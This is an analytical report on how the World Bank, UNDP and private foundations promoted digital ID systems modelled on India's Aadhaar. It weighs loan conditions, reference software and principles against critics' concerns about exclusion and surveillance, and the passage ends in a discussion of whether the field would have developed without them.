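# Development agencies' technology endorsements: the record in digital ID and e-government, and what it implies for AI

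## How development agencies back a technology

Development agencies are public bodies, such as the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), that fund or advise poorer countries. Since about 2014 they and a few large private foundations have encouraged dozens of governments to build digital identity systems. These systems give each resident a number and a record, usually with fingerprints, a face image or iris scans, that a bank or ration shop can use to check the person's identity. Their usual example was Aadhaar, India's national system. The agencies have also lent money for e-government, the delivery of public services online, and now back uses of artificial intelligence.

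An agency endorses a technology whenever it signals that governments should adopt it, whether through a loan, a ranking or a speech.

### The institutions, and how their support reaches a ministry

The World Bank, which belongs to nearly all the world's governments, lends to middle-income countries on near-market terms and gives cheap credits or grants to the poorest. The African, Asian and Inter-American development banks do much the same within their regions. UNDP has far less money and mostly advises governments and runs projects with them. The Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network, two private funders important in digital identity, make grants, and much of that money reaches governments indirectly. According to the World Bank's *The ID4D Initiative*, both help fund the Bank's Identification for Development programme (ID4D), alongside the British, French and Norwegian governments. A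 ministry may therefore take advice from World Bank staff whose work a foundation has partly funded.

Support usually starts with a request. ID4D staff assess the country's existing registers, and the World Bank's *Identification for Development* counts over 30 of these diagnostics. Design advice comes next, followed in some countries by money to build the system. The advice and the money can go to different parts of a government. In the Philippines, the Department of Finance handled the loans, while the Philippine Statistics Authority built the national ID, PhilSys. A finance ministry can therefore have its own reasons for wanting an ID programme to go ahead.

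### Forms of endorsement, from strongest to weakest

The strongest tool is a condition on a loan. The World Bank's *Development Policy Financing (DPF)* explains that money from a policy loan goes unearmarked into the government's general budget, and that the Bank pays only after the government has completed agreed reforms, called "prior actions". The Philippines took a series of three such loans. One prior action for the second, a US$600 million loan in November 2020, was a pilot of PhilSys registration, which the statistics authority had run in ten places, on more than 10,000 people, at the end of 2019. The World Bank's *Promoting Competitiveness and Enhancing Resilience to Natural Disasters Sub-Program 2* (2020) also gives the expected condition for the third loan, that the government launch mass registration and use PhilSys to identify recipients of social assistance.

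PhilSys was one item on a list that ran from rice imports to alcohol taxes. Such lists are normally long. Two researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, counted about eight prior actions per operation in 2020–21, according to Devex's *World Bank attaches too many strings to COVID-19 aid, report says*. *Flawed conditions*, a critical study of 53 operations, put the average at 9.6 and argued that the conditions reflect the Bank's own preferences. In return, the government quickly gets money it can spend on anything. The Philippines got it in a year when the Bank expected the country's economy to shrink by 6.9%.

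Project finance pays for the system itself. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026), a US$350 million World Bank project supports Ethiopia's national ID, and in Nigeria the European Investment Bank and the French development agency lend alongside the World Bank. This gives a government a system it could not otherwise afford, or could afford only later. Project finance puts less pressure on a government than a policy condition does, because a government that does not want an ID system can decline the project and keep its access to budget money.

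Through technical assistance, an agency supplies a ministry with people and knowledge that it rarely has on its own staff. In Morocco, the World Bank arranged exchanges with India about Aadhaar and advised on data-protection law and on links between registers. Morocco then planned its population register around the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), free software from a university institute in Bangalore.

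Principles and standards are a less demanding form of support. The World Bank and over 30 other organisations have endorsed ten Principles on Identification for Sustainable Development, and UNDP has a safeguards initiative for digital infrastructure. Biometric Update's *MOSIP says fully aligned with UNDP's DPI safeguards initiative* reports that MOSIP's makers say their platform fully aligns with the UNDP initiative. A government that follows such a text gets a ready-made checklist and can cite it when criticised.

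Free reference software, meaning working code that any government may take and adapt, has less formal force than principles but may determine more of a system's design, because the code already contains choices about what to collect and how to check it. Philanthropic funders put about $28 million into the main example, MOSIP, at the start, and the Gates Foundation has two current grants to the Bangalore institute that together exceed that amount. MOSIP offers a pilot of three to four months with two or three thousand people, including sample devices and training for the country's engineers. Biometric Update describes the pilot as free of charge, while the Gates Foundation's *Digital IDs are an effective tool against poverty* puts the cost to a country at a few thousand dollars. The foundation says pilots once took 18 months, long enough for governments to change before the end. Most countries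 that finish a pilot go on to a real rollout, and MOSIP's managers now report work with 29 countries and more than 185 million issued identities. Governments save the licence fee and avoid dependence on one supplier's code, but they still pay for scanners, deduplication software, card printing and a firm to integrate the system. Donors fund the core software, and development loans pay for much of the national build.

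Rankings promote a technology by comparing countries. The United Nations scores every member state in its E-Government Survey, and a minister whose country climbs has a number to show voters and investors. ID4D counts the countries that have digital ID systems but does not rank them. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) reports that 89 countries had such systems in ID4D's 2025 data, up from 81 in 2021.

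Study tours let officials see a system and meet the people who run it. *How digital public infrastructure supports empowerment, inclusion, and resilience*, a World Bank post published by eTrade for all, describes workshops in Bangalore where representatives of Indonesia, Nigeria, Togo, the Philippines and more than 15 other countries presented their plans. ID4D also helps delegations attend ID4Africa, the annual meeting of African identity agencies and their suppliers.

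Public praise is the weakest form of backing and requires no spending. In *WB Approves New PH Project to Support Competitive and Resilient Recovery* (2021), the World Bank's announcement of the third Philippine loan, one of its senior economists said that PhilSys was expected to increase access to public services. The Gates Foundation writes that Aadhaar "transformed life for people across India". A government that follows an agency's advice can use such praise to gain credibility at home.

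### How a biometric identity system works

In *A Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems*, written for the World Bank, Dunstone (2021) describes a process that begins with enrolment. A person brings a birth certificate or another document or, if they have none, a recognised "introducer" who vouches for them. An operator records the person's details and captures their fingerprints, face or irises, repeating the capture if the quality is poor. Software then reduces each image to a template, a compact record of its distinguishing features.

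Some people cannot give usable fingerprints or iris scans. Manual work wears fingerprints down, and age makes them harder to read. In 4.5 million records from the UN refugee agency, 9% of people could not give four good fingerprints and 14% could not give scans of both irises. Collecting both fingerprints and iris scans reduced failures considerably.

The next step is deduplication, which compares the new enrolment with everyone already on file to stop one person from holding two identities. Each comparison yields a similarity score. Commonly, the system treats scores above an upper threshold as a match and scores below a lower one as no match, and sends those in between to a human.

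A register of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 600 million billion for the 1.1 billion people then enrolled in Aadhaar. Gelb and Metz's *Identification Revolution* cites 2012 tests that suggest an error rate below 7 in a trillion. If that is a rate per pair, there could still be up to about four million false matches across the whole register, so even a very accurate system needs staff to look at doubtful cases.

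Once the record has passed, the person gets a number and perhaps a card. Later checks use one-to-one authentication. The person gives the number and a new scan, and the system compares the scan with the record under that number. It accepts the claim if the match score clears a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more rightful holders. Turning away a rightful holder who needs the check to collect food or a pension is an exclusion error, the denial of a service to someone entitled to it. Dunstone therefore treats a fallback procedure as a requirement for basic services.

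A good deduplication result is weak evidence that authentication will work. Deduplication happens once, with purpose-built equipment and repeated attempts, whereas people authenticate every month in a village shop, with whatever scanner and connection it has.

The last step is reuse, when other services stop running their own checks and rely on the number. In a 2017 survey of 97 countries, the World Bank's *Global ID Coverage by the Numbers* found that 57% of people with a national ID had used it to get a SIM card or mobile service and 45% to use financial services. Each added use makes the number more valuable to those who have it and puts people without one at a greater disadvantage.

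### Foundational and functional ID, legal identity and uniqueness

A foundational ID is meant for many uses. ID4D defines it as a system that exists "to manage identity information for the general population", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Foundational identity*. A functional ID serves one purpose, such as voting or health insurance. Gelb and Metz write that donors paid mostly for functional IDs for about two decades, leaving many countries with several registers that did not connect. They argue for a more strategic approach largely because of that waste.

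Legal identity means that the law recognises a person's existence, usually because a civil registry recorded the birth. In 2015 the United Nations made "legal identity for all" by 2030 one of its Sustainable Development Goal targets, and agencies often cite that target when they support biometric ID, though the two fit only loosely. Deduplication can show that a person appears only once in a database, but not that the name, age or birthplace in the record is true, because those details come from the documents or the introducer at enrolment. A birth certificate gives legal identity with no biometrics at all. Gelb and Metz point out that the only numerical indicator for the target was the share of children under five with a registered birth, which a country could raise without collecting biometrics. Neither proof of uniqueness nor proof of legal identity amounts to citizenship, and the World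 Bank's *Eligibility* advises countries to open foundational systems to resident foreigners as well.

### Digital public infrastructure

Over the past few years the agencies have begun to treat digital ID as part of digital public infrastructure (DPI), a wider term for shared digital systems on which other services run. The standard three are identity, payments and data exchange, and DPI is usually compared to roads and bridges. In a cash transfer, for example, the ID system confirms who the recipient is, data exchange lets the welfare office check eligibility against other registers, and the payment system delivers the money.

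*Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* (Clark, Marin and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's framework, defines DPI as "foundational, digital building blocks designed for the public benefit". It requires such systems to be inclusive, open and protective of privacy, and lists exclusion, misuse of personal data and lock-in among the risks. Because the definition includes goals as well as a description, a country can build all three systems and still fall short of DPI in the Bank's sense. The G20 digital ministers agreed on a similar description in August 2023, under India's presidency, and called the concept evolving.

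### What would have happened otherwise

The World Bank takes some credit for that agreement. *The 2023 ID4D and G2Px Annual Report* gives the Bank's programmes a "key role" in the support to India's presidency that helped make DPI a global priority. Everything else here depends on whether such backing changed what governments did. Measuring that effect means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, what would have happened without the endorsement, which can only be estimated because nobody can observe it.

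There are reasons to think this backing made little difference. The Gates Foundation writes that by 2018 more than 60 countries, including every country in sub-Saharan Africa, were already trying to develop digital ID. The Philippines passed its PhilSys law in August 2018, before the loan series began in 2019, and finished its pilot eleven months before the date of the loan document that lists the pilot as a condition. This suggests that the Bank paid for reforms already under way.

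The same dates also allow the opposite reading, that the government acted in order to qualify for the loans, since prior actions always come before the money. ID4D had been advising the Philippine authorities since 2017, a year before the law. The Bank's summary, which eTrade for all republished, describes the loans as "supporting" the introduction of PhilSys, which is consistent with either reading.

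More data of the same kind would do little to show how much endorsement affects adoption. Agencies work where governments are already interested, so the countries with loans would probably have adopted more digital ID than others anyway. The forms of endorsement also arrive together. The Philippines, for example, had advice, free software, policy loans and praise within about four years, and no one can say which mattered. There is also hardly any clean comparison group. The World Bank reports having helped more than 80 countries with identification or civil registration, according to Biometric Update's *New Digital Public Infrastructure program from World Bank aims for inclusivity*, and the rest could read the same guides and attend the same conferences.

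Even if an agency had no effect on whether a country built an ID system, it could have had a large effect on when and how the country built it. Without the agencies, a government might have built its system five years later, bought it from a commercial vendor, left out the biometrics, or passed a data-protection law first.

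## Three views of the agencies' role in the spread of digital ID

Writers on digital ID disagree about how far the agencies shaped the timing and design of national systems. Agency staff say the agencies helped governments meet a real need and made the resulting systems safer. Human rights lawyers and campaigners say the agencies spread one risky model before the evidence supported it. Other writers, mostly scholars of African elections and identity systems, give more weight to governments and suppliers, who had their own reasons to want biometrics.

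### The agencies' view: ID opens services, and shared systems cost less

The agencies start with what people lose when they cannot prove who they are. According to the World Bank's *Digital and AI*, 800 million people have no official ID, which limits their access to digital public services, finance and health care. *Why women lack ID*, from Women's World Banking, gives 2025 survey figures from countries with a wide gender gap in ID ownership, where 32% of women without ID said they could not receive government financial support, 30% said they could not vote and 25% said they could not get medical care. *Identity in a Digital Age*, from USAID, the United States' former aid agency, went further and suggested that no single factor may matter as much as official identity to a person's share in the gains of global development.

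The best reply is that people need an ID only because someone asks for one. The *Consultation response for ID4D on the Principles on Identification for Sustainable Development* (2020), by the London campaign group Privacy International, makes this case, arguing that the strongest tool against discrimination is to remove the ID requirement or, failing that, to accept many kinds of proof. A new ID can also cut people off from the services it was supposed to help them reach. Ugandans now need the national ID, Ndaga Muntu, to get health care and social benefits, to vote, and to obtain a bank account or a mobile phone, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Everyone Counts Initiative*. The centre, part of New York University's law school, spent seven months on research with two Ugandan organisations. They found that the system shut out large parts of the population, and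 documented the effects on pregnant women seeking care and older people seeking benefits.

The agencies seem right about banks, and the critics seem right about clinics. Rules against money laundering require banks to verify their customers' identity, so a person without ID will struggle to open an account whatever the welfare ministry decides. A clinic can treat a pregnant woman without a national ID number, so a government that demands one has chosen to do so and could drop the requirement.

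The agencies also argue that one shared system costs less than many separate ones. USAID gave the example of biometric voter registration, where a person might hold cards from several recent elections, each registration paid for by a different donor and run by a different organisation. The registers could not exchange data because their formats differed or were proprietary. Clark and colleagues make the same point about whole governments, where the state pays several times for the same function if each ministry builds its own system. They also report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, countries that already had digital public infrastructure reached three times more people with emergency aid than countries without it. Thailand could pay informal workers quickly because it could link a digital ID to a bank account or e-wallet.

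The threefold figure probably overstates the infrastructure's effect, since countries that had built such systems by 2020 were also likely to have stronger administrations and more bank accounts. The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) gives a more specific before-and-after figure from the Philippines, where the time to process a benefit fell from four days to one. Other reforms in the same years may have contributed.

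Lower costs do not settle whether sharing is wise. Privacy International objects to the same sharing that saves the money. If every office uses the same number, anyone with access to several databases can combine them into one picture of a person's life, and the state gains what the group calls a "kill-switch" over that person's participation in society. Keeping six bad registers wastes money, but an error in one does not carry over to the other five.

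There is also a practical limit, which the Bank acknowledges. Sangbu Kim, its vice president for digital work, told a panel covered by Devex that digital public infrastructure first needs internet access, which needs electricity. In low-income countries, 27% of people use the internet.

### The Principles on Identification, and the claim that advice makes adoption safer

The agencies' last premise is that governments will build these systems anyway and will build them better with advice. Their main evidence is a set of ten principles that the World Bank and the Center for Global Development facilitated in 2017. The World Bank was one of 15 organisations that endorsed the first edition. The second edition, the World Bank's *Principles on Identification for Sustainable Development* (February 2021), has 30 endorsers. They include UN agencies, regional development banks, the Gates Foundation,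 Mastercard, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the Secure Identity Alliance, a trade body for ID suppliers, but no borrowing government in its own name.

The ten principles fall under inclusion, design and governance. On inclusion, countries should give all residents proof of legal identity from birth to death and issue the first credential free. No one should lose a service because a device or a connection failed, so every system needs a procedure for exceptions. On design, each person should have only one identity within a given system. Governments should use open standards so that they don't become dependent on one supplier, collect as little data as possible, and weigh any savings against the risk of wrongly excluding more people. On governance, they should have enforceable data-protection law, clear institutional responsibilities, independent oversight, and a quick and cheap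 way to settle disputes.

These principles are demanding, and a system that met them all would avoid most of the criticism in the rest of this section. But they are voluntary. Endorsers apply them "consistent with their respective mandates, operational policies, and rules", and the text includes no procedure for checking whether a project complies and no consequence if it doesn't.

Governments have still used the principles, according to the World Bank's *10 principles for good ID* (2021), written by two of its staff. It reports that Nigeria's identity commission drew on them for a plan to cut the items of data it collects from 80 to 10. The Philippines used them in planning PhilSys, which lets people with no documents register and protects the permanent number by substituting tokens for it. Eight other countries are named as having put the principles into their policies or strategies. Nigeria's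 cut was still a plan when the Bank cited it. If it went through, it was a real gain in privacy that a vendor would have had little reason to suggest.

Privacy International had recommended that the Bank publish an analysis of how every ID project it funds or assesses applies the Bank's identity principles. The group knew of no such analysis from the Bank. In Britain, an advisory committee on which the group sits had written its own identity principles, and the government then published an analysis of how its online identity service, Verify, applied them, so that anyone could check. The group also thought the Bank had too many roles, as funder, analyst and proponent of ID systems and owner of the principles for judging them, and proposed that a more open body take over the principles.

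The 2021 edition met some of Privacy International's requests. Its long passage on risks covers exclusion, surveillance and function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes nobody approved at the start. It says that builders should clearly define a system's purposes. Privacy International also wanted the word "unique" removed, because establishing uniqueness usually means building a central biometric database. The endorsers kept the word but specified that uniqueness within one system does not require a single permanent number for all purposes. The text says systems should limit their collection of sensitive data, and a footnote counts biometrics as such data. The group had suggested telling governments to avoid central biometric stores, but the text does not do so, and it keeps its earlier position on ownership. The Secure Identity Alliance, whose members sell ID systems, says in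 its *10 Principles for Good ID* (2021) that it worked on the new edition with 28 other organisations.

The World Bank states on its 2026 programme page that since 2015 it has helped 80 countries introduce digital identity systems and deliver cash assistance. A similar count quoted by Biometric Update also covers civil registration, so it may include countries that received advice on their birth registers. The Bank's figure shows how many countries it has helped, but not whether the resulting systems are safer than those governments would have built alone.

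### The rights critics' view: one model, ahead of its evidence

The fullest statement of the opposite view is the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's report *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (2022). The centre objects to a particular model of identification, which it argues draws heavily on Aadhaar, and not to identification as such. It concedes that some promoters have good intentions.

That model provides what the centre calls an economic or transactional identity. A biometric check establishes that a person is unique, and the resulting number lets them deal with banks, phone companies and welfare offices. The centre thinks the ultimate purpose is to ease transactions and to bring poorer people, and the data on their behaviour, into the formal economy. The centre's press release, *World Bank and co. may be paving a 'Digital Road to Hell'* (2022), cites a speech by the executive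 chairman of ID4Africa as evidence of how the field sees itself. He told its 2022 meeting that digital ID is no longer about identity alone and now works with payments, digital signatures and data sharing.

The centre says that the new model commonly sidesteps questions of legal status and the rights that come with it. A person can use a birth record to claim a nationality, but can't use a unique number to do so. A government can enrol a stateless woman, issue her a number and count her as included while she remains stateless.

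The centre says so many countries chose the model at about the same time because the World Bank, governments, foundations, vendors and consultants built a "manufactured consensus" that digital ID was a precondition for development and even for human rights. It says nobody had convincingly proven the benefits, while evidence of exclusion was arriving from India and elsewhere. It thinks the clearest winners are biometrics companies and the parts of government responsible for surveillance and migration control. Because the harm can be severe and "potentially irreversible", it argues that governments and agencies should slow down, and stop a system altogether where human rights require it.

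Defenders of the agencies can dispute the claim that there was one model. Clark and colleagues, writing for the World Bank in 2025, say there is "no single model or blueprint" for digital public infrastructure. Klaaren (2026), a South African scholar, sorts Africa's national systems into four ideal types according to whether identification, authentication, several parallel IDs or payments take the lead. But the Bank's statement came three years after the critique and eleven after ID4D began, so it is poor evidence of what its staff recommended earlier. Klaaren's types describe the systems countries ended up with, and countries could all have received the same advice but built different systems because their registers, budgets and politics differed.

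A better reply is that leaving out legal status, which the critics call a gap, can protect people, because a system that does not ask about nationality can enrol those whom a citizens' register would turn away. The World Bank reports that Ethiopia, which registers refugees in its Fayda system, had issued over 1,600 business licences and 6,600 work permits to refugees by late 2025. This is evidence against the idea that a status-neutral ID gives its holder nothing. It also supports the centre a little, since a work permit is a legal status that the government had to grant, and an ID number without the permit would have done much less for its holder.

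Some people who do not oppose digital ID agree with the critics that evidence of its effects is thin. The Global Development Network, a research organisation that has piloted evaluations of digital public infrastructure, says there is limited empirical evidence of its social and economic effects. The thin evidence also limits what the critics can conclude. The cases they have documented, such as Uganda, show that exclusion happens and can be grave, but not how many people gained from the same system or how the losses compare with those under the earlier paper system.

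The centre's conclusion therefore depends a good deal on whether ID systems are "irreversible". If a country can easily change a faulty system, then building one and correcting it is a reasonable way to learn, and demanding proof beforehand leaves people without services in the meantime. If the country cannot change it, it needs the evidence before it builds.

### The open letter of 2022

In September 2022 the centre and others took the argument to the Bank directly. Privacy International's *Letter from global CSOs to the World Bank* carries more than 70 signatures from activists, academics and civil society organisations. Among them are the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, who work in India, the law professor Philip Alston, the digital rights group Access Now and Kenya's Nubian Rights Forum. The signatories made five demands:

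- an independent, rights-based review of the Bank's role in digital ID, open to public consultation and delivered to its leadership by the autumn meetings of 2023;
- a review of the existing evidence, with a temporary moratorium on requiring or financing new or revised ID systems until the Bank had published it;
- transparency about the advice and money it gives, including how it uses the Principles and when it refuses a project;
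- regular meetings between civil society and senior Bank staff and donors, with people from affected communities present;
- more money for baseline studies, cost-benefit studies and human rights assessments, led by independent experts and not by ID4D.

They added that most of this applied equally to UN bodies, the Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network, and donor governments such as Britain, Australia and France. They wrote that in some countries the right course might be to decline support.

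The moratorium is the most contentious demand. Its supporters think the systems had not been tested in the right way. Marianne Díaz Hernández of Access Now called them "unchecked, untested" in a statement that appears in Scoop's *#WhyID*. Pilots such as the Philippine one test enrolment, but a few months is too short to find out whether pensioners will lose their pensions two years later, once the number has become compulsory. The signatories had this kind of harm in mind.

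One argument against a moratorium is that people without ID would have to wait for it to end. Another is that governments could have gone ahead without the Bank, on a vendor's terms and with no one present to raise the Principles. How serious that second danger is depends on who was driving adoption.

The signatories acknowledged that ID4D had been willing to talk, but complained that talking had produced no meaningful change in policy or practice. The 2021 edition of the Principles, which followed a public consultation and a workshop with civil society groups, is a partial counterexample, although it changed a text and the signatories were asking about conduct. The Bank's figures show no sign of a pause after the letter. The World Bank put ID4D's reach at nearly 60 countries in its 2023 report, Clark and colleagues gave nearly 70 in March 2025, and the programme page of May 2026 gives 80,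 though the definitions may differ. The Bank's recent publications do share some of the letter's concerns. Clark and colleagues, for instance, advise governments to work with civil society organisations early, but the signatories had also wanted to know what the Bank itself would refuse to fund.

### The view that governments and suppliers led

Governments can use ID systems for many purposes unrelated to development. A Center for Global Development case study notes that taxation, internal security and elections required identification long before the agencies took an interest. Some of the largest biometric systems also predate the World Bank's ID4D, which began in 2014. India began building Aadhaar in 2010, Indonesia launched a compulsory biometric card in 2011, and Argentina's president created a biometric security database by decree that same year. These examples come from Privacy International,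 which cites them to show how governments avoid parliamentary debate and so has no motive to play down the Bank's importance. Nigeria had a committee on harmonising its national identity cards in 2006, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Surveillance Enabling Identity Systems in Africa*.

Elections were a particularly strong motive. Gelb and Diofasi's *Biometric Elections in Poor Countries* (2016) describes how losing parties in sub-Saharan Africa often disputed results, sometimes violently. A clean voter list offered a way to remove one source of dispute. Debos's *The invention of a market* (2023) found that over half of African countries now use biometrics to identify voters. It draws on a database Debos compiled of each country's election technologies and the companies that sold them, along with interviews and observation.

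Suppliers gain from all of these uses. Debos (2025) argues that research on identification in Africa has neglected the companies that sell the technology. These companies regard the continent as the "ultimate frontier", a market that nobody has fully captured, and Debos describes them as a "postcolonial card cartel". In *Biometrics and digital identity in Africa*, a 2025 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Sani counts 49 African countries with biometric systems and says that foreign vendors dominate the market. Sani also reports that governments use the technology at borders, for SIM card registration and, in some places, to monitor political dissent. Security ministries did not need development agencies to persuade them to use it in these ways.

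Governments also learn from each other without an agency's involvement. Privacy International reports that by 2020 Aadhaar was being copied in the Middle East and East African governments were seeking Pakistan's expertise in biometric ID. On this view, an agency that offers a diagnostic and a loan is joining a project that the government already wants. An ICTworks summary of a ten-country study by the African Digital Rights Network likewise rejects as too simple the idea that African governments are rushing into biometrics because of donor pressure and vendor promises.

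Several facts fit this view badly. Donors paid for many of the voter registers, as USAID's own example shows, and Debos says donors and democracy professionals helped create the market, alongside companies and African politicians. Lighthouse Reports' *False Promise of Biometrics*, a three-country investigation, found that vendors made fortunes, but also that the World Bank and UN agencies supported the push for biometrics. The World Bank describes one of ID4D's three areas of work as "unifying and driving the identification agenda", which is more than a supporting role. The Bank has an interest in flattering itself, but this description makes it hard to say later that it only followed.

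Some ministers in recipient governments also feel that they did not lead. At a 2025 meeting on digital public infrastructure, Sierra Leone's technology minister, Salimah Bah, described a feeling of "this thing being done to us and not with us". She was talking about open-source digital tools and wanted people in the region to develop more of them.

A stronger objection is that wanting biometrics does not explain wanting one shared system. A government worried about an election can buy a voter register, and one worried about crime can buy a police database. For years donors paid mostly for such single-purpose systems. After 2014 the advice was instead to build a foundational ID and connect everything else to it. The demand may well have come from governments and suppliers, and much of its form from the agencies. India and Indonesia complicate this account, since both chose a national system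 before ID4D existed.

### What research on policy diffusion adds

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice changes the likelihood that another will make the same choice. Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion, and the agencies play a different part in each.

Under coercion, a more powerful body makes it worse for a government to refuse a policy. A loan condition is the obvious case, although a condition for a step the government has already taken, like the Philippine pilot, is closer to a reward. Under competition, a government adopts a policy because it fears losing investment or standing to a rival that has it, and rankings add to that fear. Competition is probably a minor factor in the spread of digital ID, since few investors choose a country for its fingerprint register, but quick identity checks on customers may attract banks.

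Learning means officials see what a policy did elsewhere and revise their opinion of it. Imitation means they copy a policy, whatever its results, because respected countries have it or because modern states are supposed to have it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since a delegation that visits Bangalore and goes home to build a similar system may have done either. But a government that is learning would be expected to hesitate when it hears that a system elsewhere cut people off from their rations, while one that is imitating would be expected to carry on.

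Privacy International's evidence points to imitation. It found few institutionalised audits of whether ID programmes solve the problems that justified them, and it says that other countries copy controversial systems without much reflection. If no one measures results, officials on study tours have little to learn from. The New York University centre's "manufactured consensus" argument also describes imitation, with the Bank as the main source of prestige.

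This inference has a weak point, though. A government that wants an ID for tax or policing may be learning from evidence that the system finds tax evaders, while paying little attention to the pensioners it excludes. To observers looking for a response to evidence of exclusion, this looks like blind copying. Indifference to exclusion therefore fits both the critics' view and the view that governments were pursuing their own ends.

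Adoption can also cluster without diffusion. Scanners became cheaper, mobile phones reached the poor, and bank regulators around the world tightened identity checks. Dozens of governments facing these changes could have adopted digital ID independently, and the pattern of adoption dates would look much the same. The four mechanisms also do not obviously account for suppliers, who carry information between countries and earn money when it persuades governments to buy.

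### Where the views part

The agencies and their critics both think the agencies mattered to the spread of digital ID, but disagree about whether that was good. The third view is that governments and suppliers drove adoption. If the agencies drove adoption, pausing their support would have slowed it and left time for evidence to emerge. If governments and suppliers did, a pause would mainly have removed the agencies' advice on privacy and exclusion. Many countries probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

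The three views also differ on what the agencies knew and how much it matters. The second edition of the Principles lists exclusion, surveillance, function creep and lock-in, so by February 2021 the Bank and its partners knew of the main dangers in general terms. They therefore have to argue that the benefits were likely enough, and the safeguards good enough, to justify going ahead. The critics answer that the Bank had specific findings from India and the Dominican Republic and did not adjust its support. On the third view, the timing of the evidence hardly matters, because the governments in question were not waiting for it.

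The case for waiting depends most on reversibility, the point that has had the least attention. The agencies treat lock-in as a procurement problem that open standards and careful contracts can prevent. Privacy International's concern is that biometric data can stay relevant for a person's whole life and even after their death, which no contract can undo. If suppliers and security ministries were in charge, the obstacle would be that a government could own all the code and still refuse to give up a register it finds useful.

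## How Aadhaar became the model that agencies promoted

India is the natural first test of whether agency support caused countries to adopt digital ID, because its system was the agencies' usual example. India committed to Aadhaar in 2009, five years before the World Bank began its programme advising other countries on similar systems.

### India started on its own

The Indian government said it created Aadhaar to reduce waste in welfare spending. Estimates at the time suggested that fraud and leakage (money that never reaches its intended recipients) took more than a third of the services and subsidies for the poor, as Soskis (2022) recounts in *CGD and Support to the Field of Biometric Identification for Development*. Nandan Nilekani, a technology entrepreneur, led the programme. His team used a large, decentralised network of enrolment operators to collect a few personal details, ten fingerprints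 and an iris scan from each person, and did not build on existing civil registers. Each person then received a 12-digit number but no ID card. Unusually for a national scheme, the number did not depend on citizenship or belong to any one service.

By 2015 more than 800 million people, nearly two thirds of the population, had enrolled in Aadhaar, but Parliament had passed no law to govern it. Khera (2019), an Indian economist and critic of the programme, argues that a law would have told people why the state was collecting their data and what they could do if someone misused it. Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016, and the government then made the number compulsory for many services, although it had introduced Aadhaar as voluntary.

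Soskis names no foreign funder for Aadhaar, and ID4D's advice and money cannot explain India's decision because ID4D did not exist until 2014. One World Bank official, Robert Palacios, did take part in early discussions with experts around Nilekani, after working in 2008 on a subsidised Indian health insurance scheme that used biometric smart cards. Soskis suggests that India's work drew Palacios into the field, and gives no sign that he shaped Aadhaar's design. Influence at this stage seems to have run mostly from India to the Bank.

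That is good evidence about India but weak evidence about most other countries. India had a large software industry and could pay for a national system itself. A small low-income country would have needed outside engineers and money to build a similar system, so it would have depended much more on what the agencies were willing to support.

### How a field formed around Aadhaar

The agencies' side of the story starts with Alan Gelb, a former World Bank director of development policy, who joined the Center for Global Development (CGD) in 2010 and worked on proposals to pay a country's oil revenue directly to its citizens. He found that many states had no reliable way to know who their citizens were or to make sure each was paid only once. Palacios, by then a global lead in the Bank's social protection group, read this work and contacted him.

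In September 2011 Palacios, Gelb and Julia Clark, a CGD analyst, ran a workshop on biometrics for Bank staff. Palacios also asked Gelb and Clark to find out how many Bank projects already involved identification. They found several, and the project managers hardly communicated with one another. A year later the Bank held a workshop in Bangalore for representatives of more than 25 countries, where Gelb and Clark presented the material that became their 2013 survey.

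The survey covered about 160 uses of biometrics in more than 70 low- and middle-income countries. It introduced the distinction between functional and foundational ID, which the field now uses. Gelb and Clark did not explicitly recommend foundational systems, but a Bank official told Soskis that just setting out the distinction helped move the field towards them. Palacios remembered the survey as the only good piece on the subject at the time.

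Aadhaar mattered to this research because India published performance data. Earlier large ID schemes mostly belonged to national security systems, whose managers resisted disclosure. Gelb and Clark used the Indian data to show that a government could give each person in a very large population a single identity. The data covered deduplication, not the later identity checks in village shops, but they removed the main technical doubt about whether such a system could be built.

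ID4D started formally in mid-2014, after some internal hesitation. Many Bank staff were uneasy about ID work because it meant dealing with interior ministries and electoral commissions, when they normally dealt with ministries of finance or health. The programme brought in specialists from several departments. Between 2014 and 2016, the Bank assessed ID systems in a number of countries, working with Gelb in Kenya, Ethiopia and Tanzania.

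The World Bank's ID4D programme first relied on the Bank's trust funds for individual countries. This funding was unreliable, so the programme's managers set up a dedicated fund. The Gates Foundation became its first donor in autumn 2016, and the Omidyar Network joined in 2017. Australia followed in 2018, Britain in 2019, France in 2020 and Norway in 2021. India had enrolled a billion people in Aadhaar before the first donor contributed.

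Himanshu Nagpal, the Gates Foundation programme officer who proposed the grant, said that Aadhaar had helped convince him that biometric ID was important, and that he needed Gelb's papers to convince his colleagues. Without the papers, he told Soskis, he could not have recommended an initial US$10 million, and the work might have started years later or begun small and fizzled out.

Very few people did most of this. Two of Gelb's co-authors, Clark and Anna Metz, moved from CGD to ID4D. The Gates Foundation began funding CGD's country studies the year it became ID4D's first donor. Gelb also advised ID4Africa, which Joseph Atick, a biometrics entrepreneur, founded in 2014 to complement the Bank's programme. Atick expected ID4Africa to start work that the Bank could later formalise, especially in countries where a loan was possible.

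Soskis calls these relationships "symbiotic" and regards them as a strength. The New York University centre described the same thing as "manufactured consensus". Either description fits the facts. None of these people hid their links, and Gelb's papers did discuss exclusion and privacy. But the same small group produced the research, advised the funders and ran the programme, so few people in the field had a reason to ask whether the programme should exist.

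### Would it have happened anyway?

Soskis concludes that the field would probably have developed without CGD, but considerably more slowly and with less constructive discussion between its main players. This is the closest thing to a published estimate of CGD's effect, and it has two limits.

Soskis's assessment concerns a think tank, CGD, and the World Bank's effect could be much larger. Soskis assumes that it was. One reason he gives for expecting slower growth without CGD is that the other institutions interested in identity lacked the Bank's reach and resources.

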